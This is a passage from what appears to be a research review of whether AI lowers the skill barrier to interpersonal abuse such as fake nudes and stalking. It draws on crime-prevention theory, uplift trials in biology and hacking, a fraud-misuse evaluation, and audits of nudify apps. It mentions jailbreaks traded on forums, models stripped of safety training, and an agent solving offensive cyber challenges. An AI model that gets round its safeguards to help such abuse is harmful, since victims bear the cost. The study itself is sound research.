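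A smaller obstacle reduced motorcycle theft in West Germany, which made helmets compulsory in 1980 and enforced the law progressively. Anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse now had to ride off without a helmet, which passers-by or the police would notice. Thefts fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986, a 65% drop. Car thefts were only about 6,000 higher in 1986 than in 1980, while motorcycle thefts were almost 99,000 lower, so thieves did not simply switch to cars. Bicycle thefts rose at first but ended the period lower than they began. Stealing a motorcycle required no more skill in 1986 than in 1980, but the law made it riskier for people who had not planned ahead, who evidently made up most of the thieves.

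The effect of a measure can depend on how many targets or tools it covers, as steering locks show. England required the locks only on new cars, and thieves moved to older ones. Germany required them on every car, and thefts fell immediately and stayed down. Closing one nudify tool while nine others stay open resembles the English policy, because users can move to the other nine.

Some of Clarke's other evidence is weaker. He cites as strong support the finding that cars in public car parks were eleven times as likely to be stolen as cars left for the same time in the owner's driveway. But the same difference would appear if thieves had already decided to steal a car and just preferred car parks. Evidence of a change over time, such as the helmet law, is much harder to explain this way.

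All these cases also concern the removal of an easy method, whereas AI has added one. The effects need not be symmetrical, because a person who has used a method may look for a substitute when it disappears, while a person who never had it may not be curious enough to try it when it arrives. Clarke asserts that more opportunities produce more crime and that easy ones can draw in generally law-abiding people, but concedes that the evidence for these claims needs strengthening. *The Hybridization of Street Offending in the Netherlands*, a study of an added method, found street offenders taking up phishing and online fraud. These offenders resemble the pupil only in part, because they were new to fraud but had committed other crimes, and they wanted money.

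### How often blocked offenders go elsewhere

The helmet and gas examples could be unusual. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. The evaluations contained 574 checks for side effects, and 26% of these found displacement. About as often, crime also fell among people or places that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Counting whole studies instead of checks, Clarke reports that 68 of the 102 found no displacement. Where displacement did occur, it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime.

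Interviews with offenders are consistent with this. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright asked burglars what they did after something prevented a burglary, only 43% said they would look for another target. Even professionals may commit fewer crimes when crime gets harder. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* points out that bank robbers have no fixed income to maintain and can, like anyone else, make do with less.

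These results are less reassuring for interpersonal abuse than they look. Evaluators have mostly studied whether crime moves to nearby streets. Only about 5% of the studies in the review checked whether it moved to other times, and few checked for a change in the type of offence, which is the displacement that matters most here. *Displacement* (Hesseling, 1994), an earlier review, explains that offenders are most likely to switch when the alternatives are familiar or share the properties that attracted them to the original crime. Unlike a burglar, who can choose another house, the former partner has a single victim and several familiar ways to frighten her, so he is probably much more likely to switch than the average offender in these studies.

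Whether the pupil would settle for spreading a rumour depends on what he wants. A rumour may be enough if he wants to humiliate a particular girl, but it is a poor substitute for the picture if he is curious or wants to impress his friends with it. Hesseling also notes the view that displacement may be impossible to measure when it takes several forms at once. This is a problem for measuring abuse, because some former partners who gave up making fakes might turn to threats and others to surveillance or gossip, and no single count would show the increase.

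### Predictions that could fail

The theories differ on what should happen when a tool makes abuse easier. Suppose again that 20,000 people have a motive, and that 1,000 of them attempt the offence without AI and 4,000 with it. If lack of skill was the barrier, the 3,000 newcomers should be less skilled than the original 1,000. They should also be less committed, since they did not want the result enough to learn a technique or find a helper. A small obstacle, such as a fee, a delay or an extra step, should therefore deter many of them.

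The size of that last effect depends on how much help the newcomers needed from AI. Suppose an obstacle restores a quarter of the difficulty that AI removed. If the newcomers are spread evenly between those who only just needed the tool and those who needed all the help it gave, 750 of the 3,000 will stop. Hardly any of the original 1,000 should stop, because they were willing to face the full difficulty before. If most of the newcomers needed nearly all the help, the obstacle will deter far more than a quarter of them.

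If weak motives or fear of punishment held people back, there should be few newcomers. Most people who take up the tool should have already made fakes, paid for them or abused the same victim in other ways.

| Observation | Skill was the barrier | Fear was the barrier | Most people lacked a motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| An easier tool appears, with the same risk of being caught | Many more offenders | Little change | Little change |
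| Past conduct of the tool's users | Many had never tried | Most had offended by other means | Most had offended by other means |
| Someone adds a fee or a short delay | Many stop | Few stop | Few stop |
| Being identified becomes more likely | Some stop | Many stop | Few stop |

The table accounts only for the new tool's effect on the skill required, but a private tool also reduces the risk of exposure. A rise in offenders after the tool appeared could therefore mean either that people had lacked the skill or that they had feared exposure. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by studying people who knew about the message boards where strangers made fakes on request. Using those boards required no skill, only a willingness to ask. If these people avoided the boards but later used a private tool, lack of skill cannot have been what stopped them.

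A tool that is easy to use but requires proof of identity would provide the opposite test. If most people kept using it after the requirement came in, fear of exposure was not very important to them, but it was important if they left for an anonymous tool.

The average skill of a nudify tool's users is a poor measure of newcomers' skill, because the users will include experienced offenders who switched to it for speed. The newcomers may also be younger than earlier offenders, and less skilled for that reason alone. The fairest comparison is between people of the same age who started before and after the tool appeared. The skill account would be much weaker if most of the later starters could already edit images well, or if obstacles that take a few minutes to get past made no difference to how many people used the tools.

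### Gender and power

Feminist criminologists object that opportunity theories take the motive for granted and so leave out the most important thing about this kind of abuse. Boys post photographs of themselves too, and the same software could in principle alter them, so ease cannot explain why girls and women are the usual targets. *Explaining peer-generated AI-CSAM* (2026), a criminological analysis of abuse images that young people make of one another, treats the images as a gendered harm and a form of technology-facilitated sexual abuse, particularly towards women and girls. On a feminist account, a fake nude is a way of degrading a girl in front of others, much like older forms of sexual harassment, and the technology is secondary.

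This account convincingly explains who becomes a victim, but it explains a sudden increase less well. Misogyny existed long before nudify tools, so it would have to have grown quickly just as they appeared. The two accounts can be combined. If hostility to women supplies the motive and software supplies the means, the number of offences depends on both, and a change in either has a larger effect when the other is high. The ease of offending also depends on the victim's sex, since the 2020 Telegram bot produced fake nudes only of women.

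Researchers could test the accounts against each other by comparing trends in synthetic images and older kinds of abuse. If growing hostility is the main cause, threats, rumours and unwanted sexual messages should increase along with synthetic images, whereas synthetic images should increase well ahead of the rest if the new tools are the main cause. A fall in the older kinds of abuse would suggest displacement.

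A practical objection is that reducing opportunity can turn into advice to victims, such as telling girls to take their photographs down. Cornish considers motive more than critics suggest, insisting that preventing a rape, for example, requires establishing whether it is meant as humiliation or revenge. But the theory doesn't determine whose behaviour should change, so restricting the tool and restricting girls' behaviour both count as reducing opportunity.

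### Peers and weakly governed spaces

Sutherland argued that people learn crime from those around them, who teach both the technique and the attitudes that justify it. This theory applies readily to a pupil whose friends pass around the name of a tool and laugh at the results. In his critique of situational prevention, Wortley similarly argued that a situation can create a motive as well as an opportunity, for instance when someone goes along with a group. Cornish and Clarke replied that such influences matter mainly for particular crimes and in particular settings, and a school group chat looks like one of those settings.

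Theories of peer learning and of opportunity are less opposed than they once seemed. Clarke points to a little-known paper in which Sutherland later accepted that crime depends partly on opportunity, so learning could not be a sufficient cause. Sutherland also thought people learn the techniques of crime together with the attitudes that favour it, and AI separates the two. A pupil no longer needs anyone to teach him the technique, but he may still need friends who treat the result as a joke. If so, offences should cluster in some schools and friendship groups and spread from one pupil to the next, even though every pupil can reach the same tools. If technical skill had been the only barrier, offences should instead rise fairly evenly wherever pupils have phones.

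*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) applies two further theories. The Motivation-Facilitation Model, which the psychologist Michael Seto developed to explain sexual offending, separates the desire to offend from whatever weakens a person's self-control, such as alcohol, and from circumstances such as a lack of supervision. Lawless Space Theory holds that people are more likely to behave in sexually harmful ways online where they believe they are anonymous and nobody enforces the rules. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that both theories apply to AI, because it makes abuse images seem more normal and lets people produce them privately at little apparent risk. They also think synthetic material could draw in people who would otherwise have refrained, because it seems safe or legal.

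These are reasons to expect harm, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues mostly write about what AI "may" do. Much of their argument concerns adults with a sexual interest in children, who differ from a pupil in motive and persistence. But they also observe that adolescents who make explicit images of their peers often don't understand the full consequences. This complicates the decision rule above, because a boy who doesn't know he is committing a crime will expect no punishment, and a heavier sentence will not deter him unless somebody tells him about it.

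Lawless Space Theory also offers weak governance as an alternative to skill in explaining abuse. It predicts that the same tool will attract fewer abusers on a service that visibly enforces its rules than on one that doesn't, even when both are equally easy to use.

### Jealousy and impulse

Rational choice theory seems a poor description of how a man acts when he has just learned that his former partner is seeing someone else. Levy and Schneier's doubts about defences that assume a calculating attacker also apply here. Wortley argued more generally that provocation can trigger an act before the person has considered its consequences. Cornish and Clarke answer that emotion may set the goal, but the person still looks for an easy way to reach it. On their view, even a provoked person usually responds to the opportunities available to him.

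The gas figures partly support them by showing that ease can affect what people do in great distress. Impulsive people may be more sensitive to ease than calculating ones, because their anger can fade before they master a technique, whereas an obsessive stalker's does not. A short delay should therefore prevent a good deal of abuse by people acting on impulse but almost none by people with a fixation.

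## What trials and evaluations in other fields show about helping novices

Theories of opportunity predict how people respond when an offence becomes easier, but they don't show whether AI makes one easier for a novice. Researchers can test that by giving some novices an AI system, giving others none, and comparing what the two groups achieve. They have mostly tested biology and computer hacking, where governments and AI companies worry about misuse. None of the volunteers was trying to hurt someone they knew, so the results apply to interpersonal abuse only by analogy.

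### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial randomly assigns volunteers to work with or without AI, so that on average the two groups have the same talent, patience and prior knowledge. If researchers instead compared people who choose to use AI with people who don't, they could not separate the effect of the AI from differences that already existed between the groups.

The control group normally keeps the ordinary internet, including search engines, videos and old forum threads, as the baseline. But it is hard to keep AI out of that baseline, because search engines now show AI answers above their results and volunteers can use AI on their phones. When the control group uses AI, this is called contamination, and it makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose 40% of people succeed at a task without AI and 90% succeed with it. If a fifth of the control group secretly use AI, half of that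 group will succeed, and the measured gain will be 40 percentage points instead of 50. Volunteers may also pass tips to friends in the other group, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to consider who shares information with whom before deciding whether to assign individuals or whole groups.

Researchers also have to choose an outcome measure, preferably before they see any data, and have the work scored by people who do not know which group produced it. With a poor measure, volunteers can score higher because the AI writes fluently, even when they have achieved nothing more.

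*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, draws on interviews with researchers, many of whom had seen volunteers use AI less than expected. Some volunteers did not realise that they could upload a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what had gone wrong. Most interviewees wanted participants in safety tests to have training or experience with AI. Giving the same training to the groups with and without AI keeps the effect of the training separate from the effect of the AI. It also makes the volunteers less typical of real users, since a pupil who opens a nudify tool will not have taken a four-hour class first.

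Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 to almost 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of them. A recurring complaint was that companies update their models, sometimes in the middle of a trial, and the public gets better at using them, so a result can be out of date by the time it is published.

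A trial can also separate help with making a plan from help with improving one. Gupta and colleagues had one group write an attack plan without AI and revise it with AI the next day, while a second group never used AI and a third used it from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them, and the researchers confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons. The same distinction applies to abuse, because a former partner who already has a plan needs different help from someone with no idea where to begin.

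### Biology in the laboratory and on the computer

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of novices doing physical laboratory work. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone first took a four-hour class in using AI. An independent statistician then assigned 77 of them to use the internet and chatbots from three leading companies, with the chatbots' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, and firewalls blocked every known AI tool. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples before delivering them, so the assessors could not tell whose work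 they were judging. Only four people in the control group later admitted to using AI occasionally.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result doesn't show that AI was useless.

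Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned before the trial. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could therefore be anything from a drop of about a quarter to more than a doubling, though a very large benefit is unlikely. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but even that could have been due to chance.

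The AI group's advantage was more consistent on individual steps. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and more of them began the tasks. The chatbots were good at turning a procedure into instructions but bad at choosing DNA fragments and materials, and novices could not tell when an answer was wrong. Romero-Severson and colleagues found the same problem in a smaller laboratory study, where the AI invented equipment details and confused the volunteers. Both groups in the Boston trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

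AI made a much larger difference when the work stayed on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with several chatbots were roughly three and a half times as accurate as those with only the internet (just over 17% against about 5%). Their odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

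The design was weaker than Active Site's in some respects. The written and multiple-choice results came from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI, while the other 47 mostly did one coding task each. Some participants already had experience testing or instructing language models. Even so, the gain was large and appeared in seven of the eight sets. Novices with AI also scored higher than experts without it on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

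The chatbots often did better alone than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 0.49, while novices using AI averaged 0.25. Some novices failed to get a good answer from the model, and others presumably got one but didn't trust it.

Virus design was the only set in which AI did not raise novices' scores. Novices with AI scored 0.53 and those without it scored 0.58, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues think AI added nothing because both groups had received the scientific paper that described the method, so they no longer had to find it. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because some models also refused to answer and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

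### Hacking with chatbots and with agents

Computer hacking is closer to the popular idea of a stalker who breaks into accounts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run at RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial gave 157 people, ranging from novices to people with technical training, three chains of security challenges, each covering a complete attack on a practice system. Only half of them could use AI.

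Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who solved a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, while technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences suggest that AI helps less skilled people more, but the estimates were generally too uncertain to rule out chance.

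Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this onboarding uplift, meaning help with getting started and continuing rather than with carrying out the later steps. They think AI gave people some basic skills, more motivation to continue, or both. The Boston trial is consistent with this, since more people began the tasks when they had AI.

Help getting started may matter more outside a trial than in one. A volunteer paid to sit at a desk for hours has a reason to persist after a bad start, whereas a pupil can put down his phone and give up. Such help could therefore raise the attempt rate, which the trial did not measure.

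Safeguards caused some delay. Half the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. Safeguards hindered the biology novices less, and 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty with them.

RAND researchers soon gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, using models available in April 2026 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours and used chatbots from August 2025. The researchers' instructions to the agent contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a program got stuck.

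No novices took part in the retest. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install the agent could do the same, which seems reasonable because the instructions were so simple and a chatbot can help with the installation. However, one model used progress that another had left behind, and the practice systems did not respond to the attacks, whereas a woman who notices that her former partner has been reading her messages can change her password.

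### Advice on fraud and the effect of safeguards

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers also test models without users. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Security Institute, tests models on romance scams, impersonation of a company's chief executive, and identity theft. The team wrote each scenario for three offenders: a lone person with little technical skill, a lone person with technical knowledge, and an organised group. Each conversation followed a twelve-message script that covered the crime from planning to expansion. The team completed 20,088 runs across 14 models.

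Another model graded every answer on two six-point scales, one for how ready the material was to use and one for how far it went beyond a web search. On the first scale, 1 is a refusal, 2 is generic information, 3 is a draft that needs work and 4 is material ready for immediate use. A 5 is a tool that carries out tasks with some human direction, and a 6 is a tool that does so with very little.

Most answers were of little use to a criminal. For readiness for use, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. Experts judged 67.5% to be no more informative than a basic search. The researchers did not measure what people could find by searching, so the evaluation lacks the control group that a trial would have.

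The offender's profile made very little difference. In the statistical analysis of readiness for use, the gap between the three profiles was 0.35 units, compared with 4.82 between the most and least helpful models. The models gave much the same answers to an unskilled loner as to an organised group. Those answers could help the loner far more, because an organised group may already have someone who can write a convincing script. But the loner may also fail to understand them, or not know what to ask next. A test that uses a fixed series of questions cannot settle who would benefit more, because the questions stay the same however confused the user would have been.

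Safeguards made a large difference. Someone had removed the safety training from two of the 14 models, and 22.5% of those two models' answers were ready to use or better. The more helpful of the two had only about eight billion parameters, below the size that counted as "dual-use" in NTIA's report on open models. A small model without safeguards can thus be more useful to a fraudster than a much more capable model that refuses.

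In a plain-language summary, AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* goes further, attributing the risk to safety training rather than capability and saying that the most harmful answers came almost entirely from open models with weak or missing safeguards. This second claim is hard to reconcile with the full results. Even if the two altered models had produced a seventh of all answers, they would account for little more than half of those ready to use, so other models must have produced the rest. Capability probably matters too, since reasoning models gave more help when they reasoned longer. Still, the main finding stands, because refusals kept most scores low regardless of what the models were capable of.

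The evaluation covered only text. According to the summary, pictures, voices and video might help offenders more, and those are what the pupil wants.

### What cybercriminals tell one another

Researchers can also study whether AI helps beginners by reading what those beginners write. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, collected 97,895 cybercrime forum threads that mentioned AI, dating from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to December 2025. They sorted the threads by computer and read 3,203 of them closely.

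They found little sign that AI had lowered the skill barrier. People who could already program saved time on routine code, much as they do in ordinary jobs. Beginners benefited less because they could not tell which part of a program was broken or how to ask for a fix. They also needed AI less, because most cybercrime already relies on ready-made programs that others sell or give away. A beginner with a working program gains little from a chatbot that might write a worse one.

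Beginners also came to the forums to belong to a community of hackers, which a chatbot could not offer. Sellers promoted chatbots supposedly built for crime, but users mostly asked for free access or complained about the results. By late 2024, ways of defeating the safeguards on mainstream chatbots had become harder to find and usually stopped working within days. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards can make large-scale misuse harder even when determined people get past them.

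Forum posts are an indirect measure of what people do. The data omit private groups, and many offenders may have moved to chat apps. Successful users may keep quiet, and people judge their own productivity badly. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would have produced a trade in new tools and guides, and they found none. This argument is fair for organised cybercrime, where people make money by selling things to one another, but weak for personal abuse, because a man who wants to frighten his former partner has nothing to sell. If a chatbot answers his question, he has no reason to ask it on a forum, so a fall in beginners' posts could even mean that AI is helping them.

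The researchers treat harassment as an exception. They found users who made and sold fake nudes of women for small sums, and they call harassment with AI a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime. They also infer from this trade that safeguards were keeping some customers from making the pictures themselves. The trade predates the sexualised pictures that users of a mainstream AI assistant made in January 2026.

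### Why the results differ

The two biology studies used models from about the same time, so newer AI cannot explain why only one found a large gain. The computer-based tasks ended once the novice had the answer, but people in the Boston study also had to handle cells and liquids, and a correct answer was little help if they contaminated the sample.

The number of steps in a task also affects whether a trial can detect the help AI gives. If a novice has an even chance of success at each of five steps, the chance of finishing is one in 32, or about 3%. If AI guarantees success at one step and leaves the others unchanged, the chance of finishing doubles to about 6%. With 75 people in each group, that is a difference of about two people, which is too small for the trial to detect. If the task consists only of the step that AI handles, the same help raises the success rate from 50% to 100%, which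 the trial would easily detect.

RAND's two results are harder to interpret because the retest used newer models, let them act instead of only giving advice, and removed the novice, all at once. Running the older models as agents, or giving the newer ones to novices as chatbots, would help separate these causes. The biology results suggest that removing the novice mattered, since models alone often outscored novices using them. Whatever the cause, people's failures with 2025 chatbots are no longer a good guide to what an unskilled person could do with an agent. The forum threads also stop in December 2025, before the agents that RAND tested, so they cannot show whether beginners have since found those agents useful.

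The resources people had without AI also explain part of the variation. Cybercriminals already had ready-made programs, and the volunteers in the virus-design test already had the crucial paper, so AI added little in both cases.

### What carries over to interpersonal abuse

The pupil gets a finished picture from the software in a single step on a screen. In this respect a nudify tool is more like RAND's agent than like a chatbot explaining how to grow cells. He can also check the result, because anyone can see whether a picture looks like a particular girl, whereas a novice cannot see that a DNA sequence is wrong. If the picture doesn't look like her, he can easily try again. A tool that worked only three times in ten would still give him at least one good picture in ten tries about 97% of the time, if the tries were independent. The disappointing laboratory results therefore don't give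 us reason to expect a small effect on fake images. The effect of newer tools might still look small if the control group could use the 2020 Telegram bot.

The former partner is more like the volunteers who received the crucial paper, because he already has most of what instructions could give him. Help getting started could still matter to a man who has never thought of monitoring anyone and would otherwise give up after a few minutes. An agent might also do tedious searching that he would not do himself, but none of these studies tested that.

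Safeguards probably carry over to interpersonal abuse only in part. A mainstream chatbot that refuses to help a fraudster may also refuse to help a stalker, but someone who builds a nudify tool has no reason to make it refuse. The fraud evaluation also suggests that a pupil would get much the same answer as a gang from a model that complies, because offenders need no special status or expertise to get its help.

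### A trial with harmless tasks

Researchers could measure some of this without harming anyone, by giving adults tasks that need the same skills as abuse but have innocent results. The Boston trial is a useful precedent. Its participants gave written consent, an ethics board approved the protocol, and the researchers separated the laboratory work into discrete tasks instead of having anyone carry out a complete project. A similar trial for interpersonal abuse might use these tasks:

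| Abuse it stands for | Harmless task | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic intimate imagery | Make a picture of a consenting adult, fully dressed, in a spacesuit | Strangers mistake it for a real photograph |
| Impersonation | Write a message about the weather in the style of a consenting volunteer | The volunteer's friends, who have also agreed to take part, think it is genuine |
| Searching for a victim | Find an invented person's favourite café on a mock version of the internet | The answer is correct |

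The participants would be adults who use ordinary apps but fail a short test of photo editing and programming. One group would get mainstream AI tools with their safeguards on. A second would get photo-editing software and an internet connection, but no AI. A third would get the same as the second, plus a helper who does the work on request but takes a day to reply, like the strangers on the old message boards. Comparing the first group with the second would show what AI adds for someone working alone, and comparing the first with the third would show how much of that help a willing stranger could already provide. Everyone whose picture or writing the researchers used could withdraw at any time, and the researchers would delete the material afterwards.

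Telling everyone to do the tasks would measure only the success rate. To measure the attempt rate, the researchers could pay people for an unrelated survey and then offer a small bonus for an optional task. Comparing the share who start it in each group would show whether making the task easier leads more people to try it. The researchers could also make half of the AI group wait ten minutes for the tool to open, to test whether a small obstacle deters the additional people who try because of AI.

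Measuring the two rates requires trials of very different sizes. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends accepting a new causal claim only if chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed in no more than 1 in 200 trials. At that threshold, researchers would need about 18 people attempting the task in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 40% to 90%. They would need about 125 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise in attempts from 5% to 20%. They would need more people if they assigned whole households or groups of friends together, which would be wise if people are likely to share tips.

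A request for a spacesuit will not trigger a refusal, so the trial would overstate how much a well-guarded tool helps an abuser. Its estimate might be about right for a tool without safeguards. The attempt rate would be harder to apply to abuse, because a small bonus is a poor substitute for motives like jealousy or a friend's approval. A person who will not wait ten minutes for a bonus might wait all night to humiliate a partner who has left him. The trial would also miss any deterrent effect of guilt, since participants have no reason to feel guilty about a spacesuit.

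## How little skill, time and money synthetic image abuse now takes

Researchers can also measure a skill barrier without recruiting volunteers, by examining the tools. For synthetic intimate imagery, they can record how many steps and minutes it takes to make a picture, its price, how many photographs of the victim it requires, how hard the tool is to find and how often it refuses requests. These barriers matter more to some offenders than to others. A price of ten dollars may stop a pupil who has no bank card, and a need for 20 photographs may stop him if the girl has posted only three. Neither would stop a former partner who has a card and years of holiday pictures.

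### The barrier before and now

The oldest fakes were faces cut out of magazines and stuck onto nude pictures, as Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues write in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2024). Anyone could make these, but they didn't pass for real photographs. Skilled photo editing produced more convincing fakes, and early face-swap software required users to train a model themselves, according to Daffalla, Chao and Zeng in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (2026). In *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), Cui, Wu and Zhang explain that later image generators needed about 20 clear photographs of the victim, while current tools need one.

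| Method | Photographs of the victim | What the user does | Money | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo editing by hand | One | Edits the picture skilfully | Editing software | Lack of skill |
| Early face-swap software | A large set | Prepares pictures and trains a model | A powerful computer | Skill and time |
| Adapting an image generator | About 20 | Installs software and adapts a model | A capable computer | Skill, too few photographs |
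| Asking on a message board | One | Posts a request | Often nothing | No reply, exposure |
| Nudify tool | One | Uploads the photograph | Often free at first, then usually under a dollar a picture | Finding a tool, paying |

Time is harder to compare than skill or money because none of the audits measured how long a novice takes. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 nudify services that people without technical skill can use "within minutes". Some users evidently wait longer, since ten of the 20 websites that Gibson and colleagues studied sold priority in the queue.

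But the Telegram bot of 2020 was already just as quick and easy to use, so most of the fall in the barrier had happened by then. The main changes since have been in what the tools can do and how many people come across them. About half of the websites in Gibson and colleagues' study offered to place the victim in a sexual scene, and a third of the 24,105 fakes that Cui and colleagues collected in early 2026 were videos. An estimate that uses a 2021 baseline should attribute little of AI's effect to easier operation and more to these later changes.

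### What the websites offer

Gibson and colleagues found their 20 websites through lists from campaigning organisations and articles that ranked such tools. In July 2024 they went through each site as a new customer would, recording every screen, but did not upload any pictures. Nineteen specialised in images of women. Six never asked users to confirm their age, and four let them start making pictures without an account. Half mentioned, at least in their terms of service, that the person in the photograph should have consented.

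On the cheapest paid plan, a picture cost 31 cents on average, ranging from 6 cents to a dollar. Eight sites also offered a free nude, but blurred it or covered it with a large watermark until the user paid. These findings describe what the sites advertised, so a site that took the money and returned a useless picture would look the same in the study as one that worked.

Kaylee Williams, a doctoral candidate at Columbia, chose 29 "undressing" apps from 101 candidates. Bernard (2025), in *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps*, reports that 26 of them had a free trial or a free tier, and about two thirds rewarded users for recruiting others. For ethical and legal reasons, Williams left out apps that did not require both users and subjects to be adults. This removed the least restrictive apps from the sample, some of which a pupil might well have come across.

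Someone who wants only one picture will usually pay either nothing or about ten dollars, and hardly ever the average price of 31 cents. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as one to five free pictures, followed by bundles of credits that start at $9.99. Only six of the 29 apps Williams studied sold single pictures or small bundles. For a pupil, having to pay at all may be a bigger obstacle than the amount.

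Age checks are a smaller obstacle. Of the 181 websites ISD identified, it could reach 163 from the UK in April 2026. Only two of those verified that users were adults, while 61 asked users to click "yes" and 100 had no age check. UK law had required sites that host pornography to carry out robust age checks since July 2025.

### How often apps refuse

Daffalla and colleagues tested whether face-swap apps refuse to put a person's face on a nude body. They assumed an attacker who only does what the menus allow, like the abusers in Freed and colleagues' study, and who does not try to defeat safeguards. They found 420 face-swap apps in Apple's and Google's stores and excluded 265, mostly because the app could not swap faces between two pictures of the user's choice, was no longer in the store or would not run. They tested the other 155 with four pairs of AI-generated pictures, each with one picture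 of a clothed person and one of a nude body. The four people were a light-skinned woman and man and a dark-skinned woman and man.

| | Apple | Google | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a fake nude from all four pairs | 68 | 41 | 109 |
| Made one from some pairs | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Refused all four | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Apps tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

70% of the apps had no effective safeguard. A few displayed a warning against explicit material and then made the picture anyway. Of the 16 apps with partial safeguards, eight failed only on people with dark skin. Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content. Apple has no equivalent rule, which may be why apps in its store did worse. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told the news site Indicator that the underlying models were not designed to prevent this use, and that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary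 precautions.

The 70% applies only to apps that accept two pictures. The 109 apps are about a quarter of all 420 in the search results. The researchers recorded only whether an app produced a picture, not whether the picture was believable. Realism may not matter to a pupil whose friends want a joke, but it would matter to a former partner who wants the victim's employer to think the picture is real.

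The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, used a broader search and got a figure in between. For *Dangerous by Design*, published in April 2026, its testers entered seven search terms in each store from new accounts and tried the first ten results with pictures of women who did not exist. About 40% of the apps tested in each store (18 of 46 from Apple and 20 of 49 from Google) could show a woman nude or scantily dressed. The testers used only free features, which would lower the figure, but they also counted apps that showed women in bikinis, which would raise it. Both audits suggest that a novice who tried several apps would probably find one that worked.

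### How people find the tools

App stores have made nudify tools easier to discover. When the Tech Transparency Project's testers searched both stores, the stores suggested further search terms as they typed and showed them advertisements for apps that could undress women. Thirty-one of the apps were rated suitable for minors. When ISD searched the stores again in June 2026, apps that openly advertised this use no longer appeared. However, none of the apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested mentioned this use in their descriptions, so a store that removes apps by keyword would miss them.

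ISD found links to nudify tools on the first page of results from each of the UK's three most popular search engines. It also asked six chatbots for a list of these tools. All six refused, but that probably makes little difference to a user who can use a search engine instead.

ISD also looked at how visitors reached the ten busiest websites between December 2025 and February 2026. About 52% came directly, 25% through a search engine and 16% from links on other sites. Social media accounted for less than 4%, and display advertising for less than 3%. A direct visit normally means that someone typed or bookmarked the address, but traffic software often counts links from private messages as direct too. The figures are therefore consistent with people sharing the sites' names in group chats, as theories of peer learning would predict, but also with customers returning.

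Promotion can still matter despite advertising's small share, because someone who first arrives through an advertisement may return directly many times. ISD found more than 600 copies of one advertisement for a nudify tool on Facebook and Instagram, posted between April and July 2025. Eight of the websites in Gibson and colleagues' study paid outsiders between 25% and 50% of the revenue from customers they brought in. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) treats such promoters as a distinct group in the trade. An offender therefore doesn't have to look for a tool, because other people earn money by promoting it to him.

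### Tools that need adapting and tools that work at once

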